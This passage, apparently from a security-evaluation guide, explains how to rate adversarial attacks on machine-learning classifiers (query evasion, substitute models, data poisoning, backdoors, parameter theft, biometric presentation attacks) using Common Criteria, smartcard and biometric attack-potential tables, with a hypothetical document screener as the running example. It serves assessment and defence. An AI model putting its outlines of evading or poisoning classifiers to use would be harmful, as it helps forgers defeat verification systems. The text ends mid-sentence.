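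The document screener puts no penalty on refusals, so a forger has no reason to avoid them. If the operator closed each account at its seventh refusal, ten accounts would allow 70 refusals, fewer than the 79 in the stealthy attack. The limit of five uploads a day would delay the same attack by only a week, since ten accounts can make 311 uploads in seven days. The query counts are for reaching a median size of change, so some pictures would need fewer refusals, and closing accounts this way wouldn't stop every attack. It would also shut out honest applicants with bad cameras.

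Each accepted upload also uses up part of the forger's daily allowance and leaves an application on file for somebody to examine later. An operator might also notice hundreds of nearly identical pictures of the same licence. Researchers have built detectors for such sequences, but Debenedetti and colleagues leave them out of their measure of stealth. A supplier's claim that depends on this kind of monitoring has to include it among the operating conditions.

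None of these controls affects a forger while he prepares his attack on a substitute model that he built without querying the screener. He can prepare for months at home and needs only a few uploads at the end.

### Which changes to the input count

The bound D(x, x′) ≤ ε depends on which measure of distance D stands for. Write δ = x′ − x for the difference between the altered input and the original, and δᵢ for the change to the i-th colour value. Two common measures are

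‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm again), and

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the Euclidean distance.

The same number sets very different limits on the two measures. In a picture with 150,528 colour values, changing every value by 0.05 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19. A Euclidean bound of 5 is therefore much stricter than a maximum change of 0.05. This probably explains much of the difference between Shukla and colleagues' results on ResNet50. Their attack succeeded on 67% of pictures with a maximum change of 0.05, 20% with a Euclidean bound of 5, and 67% with a Euclidean bound of 20.

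Real systems can also restrict changes in ways that a formula omits. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so an attacker can't make a change smaller than 1/255. Debenedetti and colleagues found the commercial detector much harder to evade than their research models and suspect that this was the reason. They had to allow changes of up to 32/255, four times the limit they had used elsewhere. These changes were visible but didn't alter what the pictures showed.

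#### Changes that survive a camera

An attacker who can submit an image file controls every pixel. One who has to show an object to a camera has less control, and his changes must work at different distances and angles and in different lighting. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face recognition system overlook the wearer or mistake him for somebody else.

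Yamaguchi and Aoki separate digital from physical attacks near the top of their attack trees because the two need different access. To attack a car's sign recognition digitally, an attacker must insert altered images between the camera and the classifier in real time. A physical attack needs only stickers on the sign, so they expect it to be more common. For the document screener, digital attacks should be more common because the form accepts uploaded files. If the operator required applicants to photograph their documents live in an app, a forger would have to print the altered licence or break into the app, and whoever makes the claim would have to specify which of these attacks it covers.

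#### Changes that keep the attack useful

A malicious file must still work after the attacker alters it. Malware has to run, and a phishing page has to persuade people to enter their passwords. Many classifiers of these files use features, such as the number of links on a page. A researcher can easily change those numbers in a table without producing a page that has them. *Raze to the Ground* (2023), a paper on phishing detectors, calls attacks that alter only these numbers "feature-space" attacks and those that alter the page's address, code or appearance "problem-space" attacks.

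Feature-space attacks can still be realistic if the attacker can build a file that matches the altered features. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, requires this for using gradients on hand-designed features. The requirement is often hard to meet. Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies in which attacks borrowed from image recognition produced impossible inputs, because the features of network traffic depend on one another.

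A picture submitted to the screener counts as a successful forgery only if it shows the false name and photograph that the forger needs. A blend that the screener accepts because it is mostly the forger's genuine licence is useless to him. The rule also works in the forger's favour, because it doesn't limit how much he can change the picture. He chooses his own starting picture, so a limit of 0.05 per colour value would leave out many forgeries that the operator wants the screener to reject.

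### How much training data, and whose labels

Anyone making a claim about poisoning should state what share of the training data the attacker supplies and whether he controls the labels. Ten accounts that each upload five pictures a day can submit 1,000 pictures in 20 days, which is 1% of the screener's retraining set of 100,000. This assumes that the operator keeps every upload, including the refused ones, and uses them all in the next retraining. If the operator instead drew the 100,000 at random from an archive of a million, only about 100 of the forger's pictures would be included.

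Vassilev and colleagues give no general threshold for how much data an attacker must poison, and the amount varies greatly with the attacker's goal. An attacker may need to mislabel a large percentage of the data to make a model worse overall, and the operator can usually detect the damage from a drop in accuracy. An attacker who wants to change the model's answer for a few chosen inputs needs only a handful of mislabelled examples, and overall accuracy may hardly change.

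Poisoning aimed at one group of inputs falls between these cases, because the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the group. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 submissions are driving licences from one small region, and the forger uploaded 1,000 of them. He supplied 1% of the whole set but a third of the data for that region. The claim should therefore give the attacker's share of the smallest group he might target as well as his share of the whole set.

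It also matters whether the attacker can change labels. In the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels to the class they wanted. Clean-label backdoors usually require more poisoned examples because the attacker cannot change the labels. They are more realistic when someone else does the labelling, as when antivirus software labels files that strangers have submitted.

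The forger's control over labels depends on how the operator produces them. If a clerk checks and labels every submission, the forger is limited to clean-label poisoning unless the clerk is fooled. If the operator instead reuses the screener's answers as labels, every accepted forgery enters the next training set labeled as genuine. Each successful evasion then also poisons the training data with a false label, which may make the next forgery easier.

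Attackers have poisoned systems that learn from their users. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down in 2016 after less than 24 hours of online conversations, and large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter in which attackers sent millions of emails. In a third case, people submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, and the malware service VirusTotal then misclassified that family. All three systems kept updating on new data after release, as the screener does. These cases don't establish what share of the screener's data an attacker would need to poison.

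### What real attackers do

The access that researchers assume may differ from what attackers have. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that actual attackers rely on simple tactics. Part of its evidence is the study of a commercial phishing detector mentioned earlier, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of all 100 pages, so others can check how simple the alterations were.

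The study is good evidence that simple alterations cause trouble for a product in use, and an evaluator who tests only optimised pixel changes would miss them. But the 100 examples are about 2% of the samples that the detector was unsure about and passed to human analysts. That set excluded pages the detector confidently accepted as harmless, and a skilled attacker would aim for confident acceptance. An operator therefore can't use the study to estimate how often optimised attacks occur or how well the detector would resist one.

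Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. The forger can do much the same by hand by uploading a few versions of his fake licence each evening.

A published case can show that an attack is possible but still be weak evidence of how likely it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world examples, mostly from a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. In some, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

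Deployed systems differ in the access they give. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) observes that outsiders aren't meant to query network intrusion detectors, and argues that the most practical attacks on them are changes made without any feedback. The document screener, by contrast, is meant to take queries from outsiders. A claim that relied on the attacker having no query access would therefore be reasonable for the intrusion detector but absurd for the screener.

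*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares practitioners' systems with the assumptions in research. Such a comparison can show researchers which forms of access are worth studying. It can't establish how attackers behave, since practitioners describe the systems they run and may not know who has attacked them. It also can't settle the access entry for a particular product, which the screener's operator can do better by opening a few accounts himself, counting the uploads that get through and tracing which of them end up in the training set.

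## Calculating attack potential with the Common Criteria table

The document screener's operator can calculate that 1,000 uploads take 200 days from one account and 20 days from ten. An attack-potential rating converts the time an attack takes into points, and does the same for the skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, so that an evaluator can add them up. Annex B of Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), known as the CEM, describes the method. Evaluators apply it separately to each attack path, which is a complete sequence of steps by which an attacker reaches the goal.

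### The five factors

| Factor | What it measures | Levels and points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | General knowledge of the technology and of attack methods | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
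| Knowledge of the product | Information about this particular product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | How much access the attack needs, and how hard that access is to get | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Hardware, software and other tools | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

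Time can contribute more points than any other factor. An attack that takes an expert more than six months scores 25 points, which puts it in the top band, even if it needs only public information, unrestricted access and an ordinary computer. The definition of elapsed time doesn't distinguish working time from waiting time, so a forger who spends five minutes each evening uploading pictures for 200 days gets the same 19 points for time as one who works full-time over the same period.

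A proficient attacker is familiar with how products of this type behave. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms and can devise new attacks. The "multiple experts" level applies only when different steps of the attack require experts in quite separate fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient.

The rating for knowledge of the product depends on how closely the developer guards the information. Information is restricted if the developer shares it with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive if only certain teams in the company have it, and critical if only a few individuals do.

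The window of opportunity is rated easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product. It is moderate if the attack needs less than a month and fewer than 100 samples, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least 100 samples. There is no window if, for example, the attack takes two weeks but the owner changes the key every week.

Standard equipment, such as a program from the internet, is easy to get. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, and the Common Criteria give hundreds of PCs linked across the internet as an example. Bespoke equipment may be very expensive, have controlled distribution or need to be specially made.

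When an attack path needs several kinds of expertise or product knowledge, the evaluator normally scores only the highest level. If the facts fall close to the boundary between two levels, the evaluator may choose a value between them. The factors can partly replace one another; for example, better equipment may save time.

The Common Criteria describe attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no points for motivation. Except at the extremes, the probability of an attack is difficult to derive from the attacker's motivation. Motivation matters earlier, when a supplier decides which attackers the product should withstand. For example, a forger who can earn thousands from one false licence will probably hire an expert if he needs one.

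The Common Criteria state that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. A difference of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one attack is harder than another, even when it puts them in different bands.

### From points to AVA_VAN levels

The sum of the five scores falls into one of five bands. AVA_VAN is the Common Criteria's set of requirements for vulnerability analysis, and its levels 1 to 5 determine which attackers a product must resist.

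| Total for the attack | Potential the attack requires | What the product resists if this is the easiest successful attack | AVA_VAN levels it can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | Not even Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | 1 to 5 |

The attack potential needed to break a product is always one band above the potential the product resists. If an attack rated at 21 points succeeds, the attack requires High potential, so the product resists attackers only up to Moderate and fails AVA_VAN.5. If a supplier writes "attack potential: High" without saying whether this is the potential required or the potential resisted, the product could either pass or fail AVA_VAN.5.

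To check a claimed level, an evaluator lists the possible attack scenarios, rates each one on paper and runs penetration tests where the analysis needs confirming. The evaluator then looks up the total points for each attack that succeeded. The product fails if any of these attacks falls in a band it should have withstood. Unsuccessful attacks don't affect the result, however few points they have.

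A supplier uses the table in the opposite direction, rating the attacks that the product must withstand and choosing an AVA_VAN level that matches the highest total. If that total falls in the Moderate band, the supplier can choose AVA_VAN.4 or 5. The supplier may also specify individual factors, such as expert attackers with specialised equipment, which gives a buyer more information than the name of a band.

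The levels also determine how thoroughly the evaluator searches for weaknesses. Levels 1 and 2 both require resistance to Basic attackers, but level 2 adds an unstructured analysis of the product to the search of public sources. The analysis becomes more focused at level 3 and follows a planned method at levels 4 and 5. The Common Criteria call for a search of conference proceedings and university theses only from level 3 upwards. This is a serious gap for machine learning, because researchers publish many attacks in conference papers, and an evaluator who follows the rules for level 2 could miss an attack that a forger has read about.

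#### The 2026 edition

ISO and IEC publish the same methodology under the number ISO/IEC 18045, and a new edition came out in May 2026. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists changes to the terminology and to the evaluators' individual tasks, but no new attack-potential values. However, annex B, which was informative in CEM:2022, is now normative, so evaluators using the new edition have to follow it. The annex was still informative in the 2024 draft of CEN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the European version of the standard.

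A foreword lists only the main changes, so some values may differ even if it doesn't mention them. Anyone rating a product under EN ISO/IEC 18045:2026 should take the points and bands from annex B of that standard. ISO/IEC provide the international edition free of charge. The values in this section come from CEM:2022. Evaluators who use CEM:2022 must also apply the latest errata from the Common Criteria website.

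### Why smartcards have their own table

Smartcard evaluators rate an attack in two phases. Identification covers creating the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation covers repeating it on another card with the instructions from the first phase. The CEM mentions both phases but has only one score per factor. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, scores each factor separately for each phase and adds the points. According to ENISA, the European certification scheme adopted this version in December 2025.

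Someone who relies on the card, such as a bank, needs both phases because they want to know how hard an attack is to discover and how many people could use it after somebody publishes a script on the internet. ENISA therefore assumes that a different attacker carries out the exploitation with the full instructions. It acknowledges that this is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

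| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0, a day 1, a week 2, a month 3, longer 5 | Under an hour 0, a day 3, a week 4, a month 6, longer 8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, multiple experts 7 | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 4, multiple experts 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 6, critical+ 9 | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 3, critical 5, critical+ not practical |
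| Access, by number of samples | Under 10 0, under 30 1, under 100 2, more 3 | Under 10 0, under 30 2, under 100 4, more 6 |
| Equipment | None 0, standard 1, specialised 3, bespoke 5, multiple bespoke 7 | None 0, standard 2, specialised 4, bespoke 6, multiple bespoke 8 |

An attack time of more than four months scores 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation, if the evaluator can justify extrapolating that far. A day's work scores 1 point for identification and 3 for exploitation. The higher score for exploitation makes sense because an attack that takes a day per card limits how many cards a criminal can break, while he has to discover the attack only once. If identification reveals a master key shared by all the cards, exploitation scores no points.

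The smartcard bands start higher because scoring two phases gives more points than scoring one. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists the smartcard bands by what the product resists. The table compares them with the CEM bands on the same basis.

| The product resists | CEM total for the easiest successful attack | Smartcard total |
|---|---|---|
| Not even Basic | 0–9 | 0–15 |
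| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more |

A total of 25 shows resistance to High attackers on the CEM table but only to Moderate ones on the smartcard table. A rating therefore can't be interpreted without the name and edition of the table.

The split into phases would be useful for the document screener too. Suppose a proficient forger with ten accounts spends 20 days finding an alteration that gets his fake licence accepted. On the smartcard table, identification scores 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 1 for a standard computer, or 6 in total. If the same alteration works on anybody's fake licence, the next forger can apply it within an hour. Exploitation then scores 2, for the computer, and the whole attack scores 8. If each forger has to repeat the 20 days of uploads for his own picture, exploitation scores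 8 even if a layman can run the program (6 for time and 2 for the computer), and the total is 14. Both totals are too low for a rating, but the second attack would probably lead to far fewer forged licences. The CEM table gives the original attack the same total in both cases.

### How expert groups keep ratings consistent

Two competent evaluators can easily reach different totals for the same attack. "Expert" and "specialised" are open to interpretation, and moving one factor by a single level can shift the total by four points or more. The smartcard industry reduces these disagreements by settling as many cases as possible in advance.

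ENISA based its document on the evaluation experience of the International Security Certification Initiative, through which the industry contributes, and the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), which belongs to a European group of certification authorities. The document describes agreed examples of attacks, including physical attacks, induced faults, weaknesses in random number generators and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as a chip's power consumption. An evaluator can compare a new attack with these examples instead of relying on the definitions alone.

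The document also defines the levels more concretely. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is normally standard, equipment that costs up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. A list classifies common tools. A proficient attacker can follow existing instructions and adjust parameters as a manual describes, while an expert can implement a newly published attack or invent one. The rating must reflect how difficult the attack is for people outside the evaluator's laboratory, so a laboratory can't rate an attack as easy just because it already has the right software.

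When evaluators and developers disagree about a rating, they discuss it with the certification body, which makes the final decision. Developers benefit from a higher total because it makes a successful attack less damaging to their certificate. Evaluators therefore have to record each score and the reason for it.

GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure devices, is trying to do something similar for a wider range of products. O'Donoghue, who chairs its group of attack experts, describes plans for a catalogue of hardware and software attacks, guidance on rating them and a process for finding them. Members have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. He also warns that people apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for. Counting samples makes sense if an attacker destroys several chips before succeeding, but is largely irrelevant to a remote attack.

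His example of a chained attack shows another weakness. An attacker combined four vulnerabilities to take control of Qualcomm's trusted execution environment, a protected area of a phone's processor. He estimates that each vulnerability alone would score only 6 to 8 points for identification. The smartcard method rates the attack path as a whole and scores expertise and equipment once, so needing all four would add only a few points for the extra time. An attack on the screener that combined poisoning with evasion would raise the same problem.

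Agreed examples make ratings consistent but not necessarily correct. If every laboratory treats an attack as expert work and somebody then releases a program that lets a layman carry it out, they will all overrate the expertise the attack requires. The working group responsible for the Common Criteria standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), has started a project on applying attack potential to deep learning.

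### Rating the document screener

The ratings below use the unmodified CEM table. They are illustrative and assume that every attack works, which only testing could establish. They also assume that applicants can reach the form freely, that nobody looks for suspicious series of uploads, and that a successful query attack takes 1,000 uploads.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Potential required |
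|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries from one account | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | High |
| Queries from ten accounts | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Basic |
| Substitute model, standard hardware | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Substitute model, specialised hardware | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 | Moderate |
| Stolen model parameters | 4 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 25 | Beyond High |
| Poisoning | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
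| Reuse of a published attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Basic |

The ratings of the two query attacks differ only in elapsed time. The attack takes 200 days with one account, which scores 19, and 20 days with ten accounts, which scores 4. The forger counts as proficient because he can run an existing program that works from the answers "accept" and "refuse", but he doesn't need to know how to invent such an attack.

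The forger needs up to a month to prepare an attack with a substitute model. He counts as an expert because he has to adapt known techniques to an unfamiliar target. If he could follow a step-by-step guide, he would count as proficient, and the total on standard hardware would fall from 10 to 7.

To steal the model's parameters, an attacker must break into the server that holds them or persuade someone with access to copy them. Only a few people have that access, so the information is rated critical and scores 11. The window of opportunity is moderate and scores 4 because the theft requires access to a restricted server and risks detection. Preparing the forgery takes an expert up to a month. The attack's total is 25, the lowest score in its band.

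A forger who wants to poison the model uploads 1,000 pictures from ten accounts over 20 days, then waits up to 30 days for the next retraining. The 50 days score 7 and the expertise needed to design the pictures scores 6, for a total of 13, which is Enhanced-Basic. If he knew the retraining date and finished uploading just before it, the time would score only 4 and the total would be 10, which is still Enhanced-Basic.

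The total of 0 applies when somebody has already published an alteration that works on this screener. A layman can copy it onto his fake licence in an evening. The original attacker may have needed months of expert work, but the CEM table has no separate score for identifying an attack, so publishing the attack lowers its rating even if the product is unchanged.

### The cheapest working path

If all these attacks worked, the screener would not resist even Basic attackers and would fail every AVA_VAN level. Before anyone publishes an attack, the lowest-scoring path uses ten accounts and scores 7 points, so the screener would still fail every level. Keeping the parameters secret would not change this result, because an attacker with ten accounts doesn't need them.

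If the operator manages to restrict each person to one account, the query attack takes 200 days and scores 22 points. Poisoning with 1,000 pictures takes just as long and rises to 25 points, assuming fewer pictures wouldn't be enough. But an attack with a substitute model needs only a few uploads at the end, so it still scores 10. The screener now resists Basic attackers and can meet AVA_VAN.2, but not AVA_VAN.3. If the developer also made the model resist substitute-model attacks, the query attack would be the lowest-scoring path left, and the screener could meet AVA_VAN.4.

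Averaging the totals or publishing only the highest one would be misleading, since a forger can choose the easiest method. The Common Criteria also warn that several vulnerabilities with high individual ratings can justify a lower rating in combination, because one may make another easier to exploit. Evasion and poisoning could combine in this way if the operator retrains the screener on its own answers.

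An evaluator can claim that a path requires the least attack potential only among the paths he has considered. If he never thinks of buying old accounts from other applicants, his rating leaves that path out.

### How the rating changes with the assumptions

#### The number of accounts

The account limit affects the query attack more than the forger's skill does. The table changes only the number of accounts he has.

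| Accounts | Days for 1,000 uploads | Points for time | Total with a proficient attacker | Potential required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 19 | 22 | High |
| 2 | 100 | 13 | 16 | Moderate |
| 3 | 67 | 10 | 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 4 | 50 | 7 | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 7 | 29 | 4 | 7 | Basic |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 7 | Basic |

A second account halves the forger's time and lowers the rating by six points. If opening an account requires only an email address, an evaluator has no good reason to rate the attack at 22. The Common Criteria require a similar check for password systems. When a design document states how many attempts a user can make per minute, the evaluator should confirm the number independently. For the screener, the evaluator should try to open a second account and continue up to a seventh.

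The assumption of 1,000 queries matters just as much. Successful attacks on one of the ImageNet classifiers took an average of 72 queries. With that many, a forger with one account would finish in 15 days and the total would be 7. The average comes from a different task, but it shows that a rating of 22 needs evidence from the product itself.

An evaluator can get that evidence without waiting 200 days. He can remove the upload limit from a test copy, run the attack in an afternoon and calculate how long it would take with the limit in place. For smartcards, ENISA permits such extrapolation if measurements support it, but not if it rests on intuition or a lucky success. If the evaluator uses special copies with some protections switched off, ENISA also requires him to rate the attack both with and without those copies, and he normally takes the lower total. Here, he should likewise show that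 a forger could complete the attack through the ordinary form.

#### The class of the hardware

Classifying the forger's computer as specialised raises the substitute attack from 10 points to 14. If this were the lowest-scoring attack that works, that classification would allow the screener to meet AVA_VAN.3 instead of only AVA_VAN.2.

The smartcard document suggests that standard is usually the right class. ENISA lists a high-end graphics card, the usual hardware for training a neural network, as standard. A server with several such cards could easily cost more than €10,000 and count as specialised by purchase price, but a forger can rent one for a weekend. The document counts online services as equipment and lets evaluators reconsider the bespoke class when attackers can rent a machine. The same argument should apply to specialised computers.

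Specialised hardware should score points only if the attack would take much longer without it or wouldn't work at all. Suppose an attack takes three weeks on a standard computer and five days on a specialised one. Time and equipment together score 4 for the standard computer (4 + 0) and 5 for the specialised one (1 + 4). An evaluator should use the lower-scoring combination, so the forger's access to better hardware doesn't raise the rating.

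#### The protection of the parameters

The rating of 25 for stolen parameters depends mainly on how well the developer protects them. If everyone on a development team can copy the model, the information counts as sensitive rather than critical, and the total falls to 21. If a contractor also receives the model under a non-disclosure agreement, the information counts as restricted, and the total falls to 17.

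The rating of 25 is reasonable for an outsider but far too high for the engineer who left in May with a copy of the model. He no longer needs access to the server, and he already has the information that adds 11 points to an outsider's rating. If the May model is a good enough substitute for the current one, his attack needs only up to a month of expert work and scores 10. A supplier should rate the two attackers separately, as he did when listing what each of them knew.

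#### A query limit counts only once

An evaluator could easily count the upload limit twice, under both time and window of opportunity. The CEM defines a window as moderate if the attack needs less than a month of access, and the forger with ten accounts needs 20 days. Adding 4 points for the window would raise his total from 7 to 11, and the screener would appear to resist Basic attackers. For the forger with one account, a difficult window would raise the total from 22 to 32. Neither attack would be any harder, because the extra points would come from the same days of uploading.

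The Common Criteria note that elapsed time and window of opportunity are related but don't expressly forbid counting an attempt limit under both. Their worked example supports counting it once, although the example is not entirely consistent. In it, a terminal accepts a four-digit pass number and locks for an hour after six wrong attempts. The count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can safely try five numbers every five minutes. With 5,026 permitted pass numbers, the attacker needs 2,513 attempts on average, which takes about 42 hours. The CEM gives this attack a total of 1 point. The table already assigns that point to a duration of between one day and one week, so the window of opportunity adds nothing. However, the example also describes access as easy, which would normally score another point, and calls the result "not rated" although the band table starts Basic at 0.

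The days that the upload limit adds to an attack on the screener should therefore score under time. The window of opportunity should score points only for a separate obstacle. For example, if staff looked for series of similar pictures and closed the accounts behind them, the forger would risk detection or have to obtain new accounts. An evaluator could then reasonably rate the window moderate or difficult, but would need evidence that the staff notice such series.

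Monthly retraining rules out a 200-day attack only if each retraining makes the forger's earlier answers worthless. This is unlikely, because a retrained model resembles the old one. A supplier might cite the CEM's example of the weekly key and argue that the attack has no window of opportunity because the model changes every month. Before accepting that argument, the evaluator should test whether pictures that fool June's model still fool July's.

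#### Success rates

The table has no factor for how often an attack succeeds. Suppose one alteration works on 5% of fake licences and another on 90%, and both take a proficient forger 20 days to develop. Both get a total of 7. The Common Criteria allow an evaluator to justify a different rating when an attack depends on an unlikely chance event, but they provide no scale for doing so. If a forger can keep trying with new pictures, the evaluator should convert the low success rate into extra time, which may be only a few days for the 5% alteration. If each failure leads to a police visit, the forger may get only one attempt, and adding days would not account for the difference in success rates.

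## Rating attacks on biometric recognition

Biometric recognition identifies people by traits such as the face, fingerprints or voice, and current systems mostly use trained models. Evaluators have to consider how often an attack succeeds, because a fake fingerprint may open a phone on one try and fail on the next three. They have been adapting attack-potential ratings to these systems for more than a decade, and they now usually report a success rate beside the rating.

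### Presentation attacks

In a presentation attack, an attacker shows the sensor a fake or altered trait. They might hold a printed photograph up to a phone's camera, press a gelatine copy of a fingerprint onto a scanner or play a recording of someone's voice into a microphone. Presentation attack detection is the part of the system meant to detect this, for example by checking for the texture of paper. To impersonate someone, the attacker needs a fake that gets past this detector and also matches the victim.

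The ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover only attacks at the capture device, such as a camera or scanner (ISO/IEC, 2023). They leave out morphing, in which someone enrols with a picture blended from two faces so that both people match it.

The document screener has no such sensor because applicants upload files. Suppose the operator adds a face check, in which each applicant takes a live picture of himself and a second model compares it with the photograph on the licence. A thief with a stolen but genuine licence would then need a presentation attack to pass as its owner.

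### The factors and points

The general definitions leave a lot open to interpretation for biometric products. In the slides *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, Henniger asked what it takes to be "proficient" and which equipment counts as "standard". The EU-funded project BEAT (Biometrics Evaluation and Testing) worked on an answer. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014) keeps the five Common Criteria factors and splits the rating into identification and exploitation, as smartcard evaluators do. It leaves the point values to a later BEAT report.

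ISO/IEC 19989 is the international standard for evaluating biometric systems under the Common Criteria. Part 1, *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, adds biometric requirements and evaluation tasks to those in the Common Criteria. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2020) covers presentation attack detection, including test sizes, maximum error rates and example ratings.

BIO-iTC, a community of certification bodies, laboratories, vendors and academics, drew on BEAT and the ISO work for a table of its own. BIO-iTC's *SD BIO v1.1* gives these points:

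| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, longer 8 | Up to a day 0, a week 2, two weeks 4, a month 8, longer 16 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 4, multiple experts 8 | Layman 0, proficient 4, expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 8 | Not scored |
| Access to the product | Easy 0, moderate 2, difficult 4 | Easy 0, moderate 4, difficult 8 |
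| Access to the victim's trait | Not scored | Without notice 0, non-cooperative 2, cooperative 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 2, bespoke 4 | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 8 |

Where a level has a score in both phases, the exploitation score is twice the identification score. Knowledge of the product has no exploitation score because the instructions written by the attack's inventor are assumed to contain everything the next attacker needs.

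The table splits the window of opportunity into access to the product and access to the victim's trait. The first covers how easily an attacker can buy the product to practise on, and later whether a guard or a limit on attempts hinders him. The second is new. Anyone can copy a face from the internet or lift a fingerprint from a glass without the victim noticing. Photographing an iris takes a special camera but only a moment, and a detailed 3D scan of a face needs the victim's full cooperation. BIO-iTC's evaluators normally assume that the attacker already has a good image of the trait, but the community included access to the trait anyway so that buyers can compare systems based on different traits.

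The bands are 10 points wide:

| Total for the easiest successful attack | The product resists | AVA_VAN levels it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Not even Basic | None |
| 10–19 | Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 20–29 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 to 3 |
| 30–39 | Moderate | 1 to 4 |
| 40 or more | High | 1 to 5 |

### Rating a photograph and a mask

BIO-iTC wrote the table for biometric systems in general and added three rules for systems that unlock phones and other computers. Identification time scores at most 1 point, because evaluators have to finish testing within a week. Access to the device counts as easy during identification, because anyone can buy one, and as moderate during exploitation, because the device limits failed attempts. The two ratings below follow these rules, but their other scores are illustrative.

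The first attacker prints a portrait from the victim's social media page. The second builds a mask and spends a week finding materials that get past the detector, which takes some skill and a specialised printer. Once he has written down the method, another proficient attacker with the same kind of printer needs a detailed face scan of a particular victim and two days to make the mask.

| Factor | Photograph, identification | Photograph, exploitation | Mask, identification | Mask, exploitation |
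|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Access to the product | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Access to the victim's trait | – | 0 | – | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 0 | 4 | 5 | 18 |

The photograph scores 4 in total, so a phone it unlocks fails every AVA_VAN level. The mask scores 23, so if it is the easiest attack that works, the phone resists Enhanced-Basic attackers and can meet AVA_VAN.3.

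The second result depends on the face scan. If the attacker could reconstruct the victim's face in enough detail from holiday pictures on the internet, access to the trait would score 0 and the total would drop to 19. The same phone could then meet only AVA_VAN.2.

The limit on attempts adds 4 points to every attack, so an attack that would otherwise score 6 scores 10 and no longer counts against a product that only has to resist Basic attackers.

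### Adding a success rate

Tekampe and colleagues argue that a rating and an error rate are both needed. A system that recognises 99% of fakes may still be easy to break if one "golden fake", made from a particular material, gets through almost every time. A rating shows how hard a fake is to make, but not whether it works once in two tries or once in two hundred.

BEAT's first solution was to include the number of tries in the rating. Tekampe and colleagues proposed rating the window of opportunity as easy for a fake that needs one to three tries, medium for five to ten and difficult for more than 50. These ranges leave gaps, so a fake that needs 20 tries has no level. BIO-iTC's table instead assigns scores to limits on attempts, and evaluators measure the success rate separately.

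The measurements follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, which sorts fakes into species according to how somebody makes them. Printed photographs are one species and silicone masks another. Two error rates describe how well a species works:

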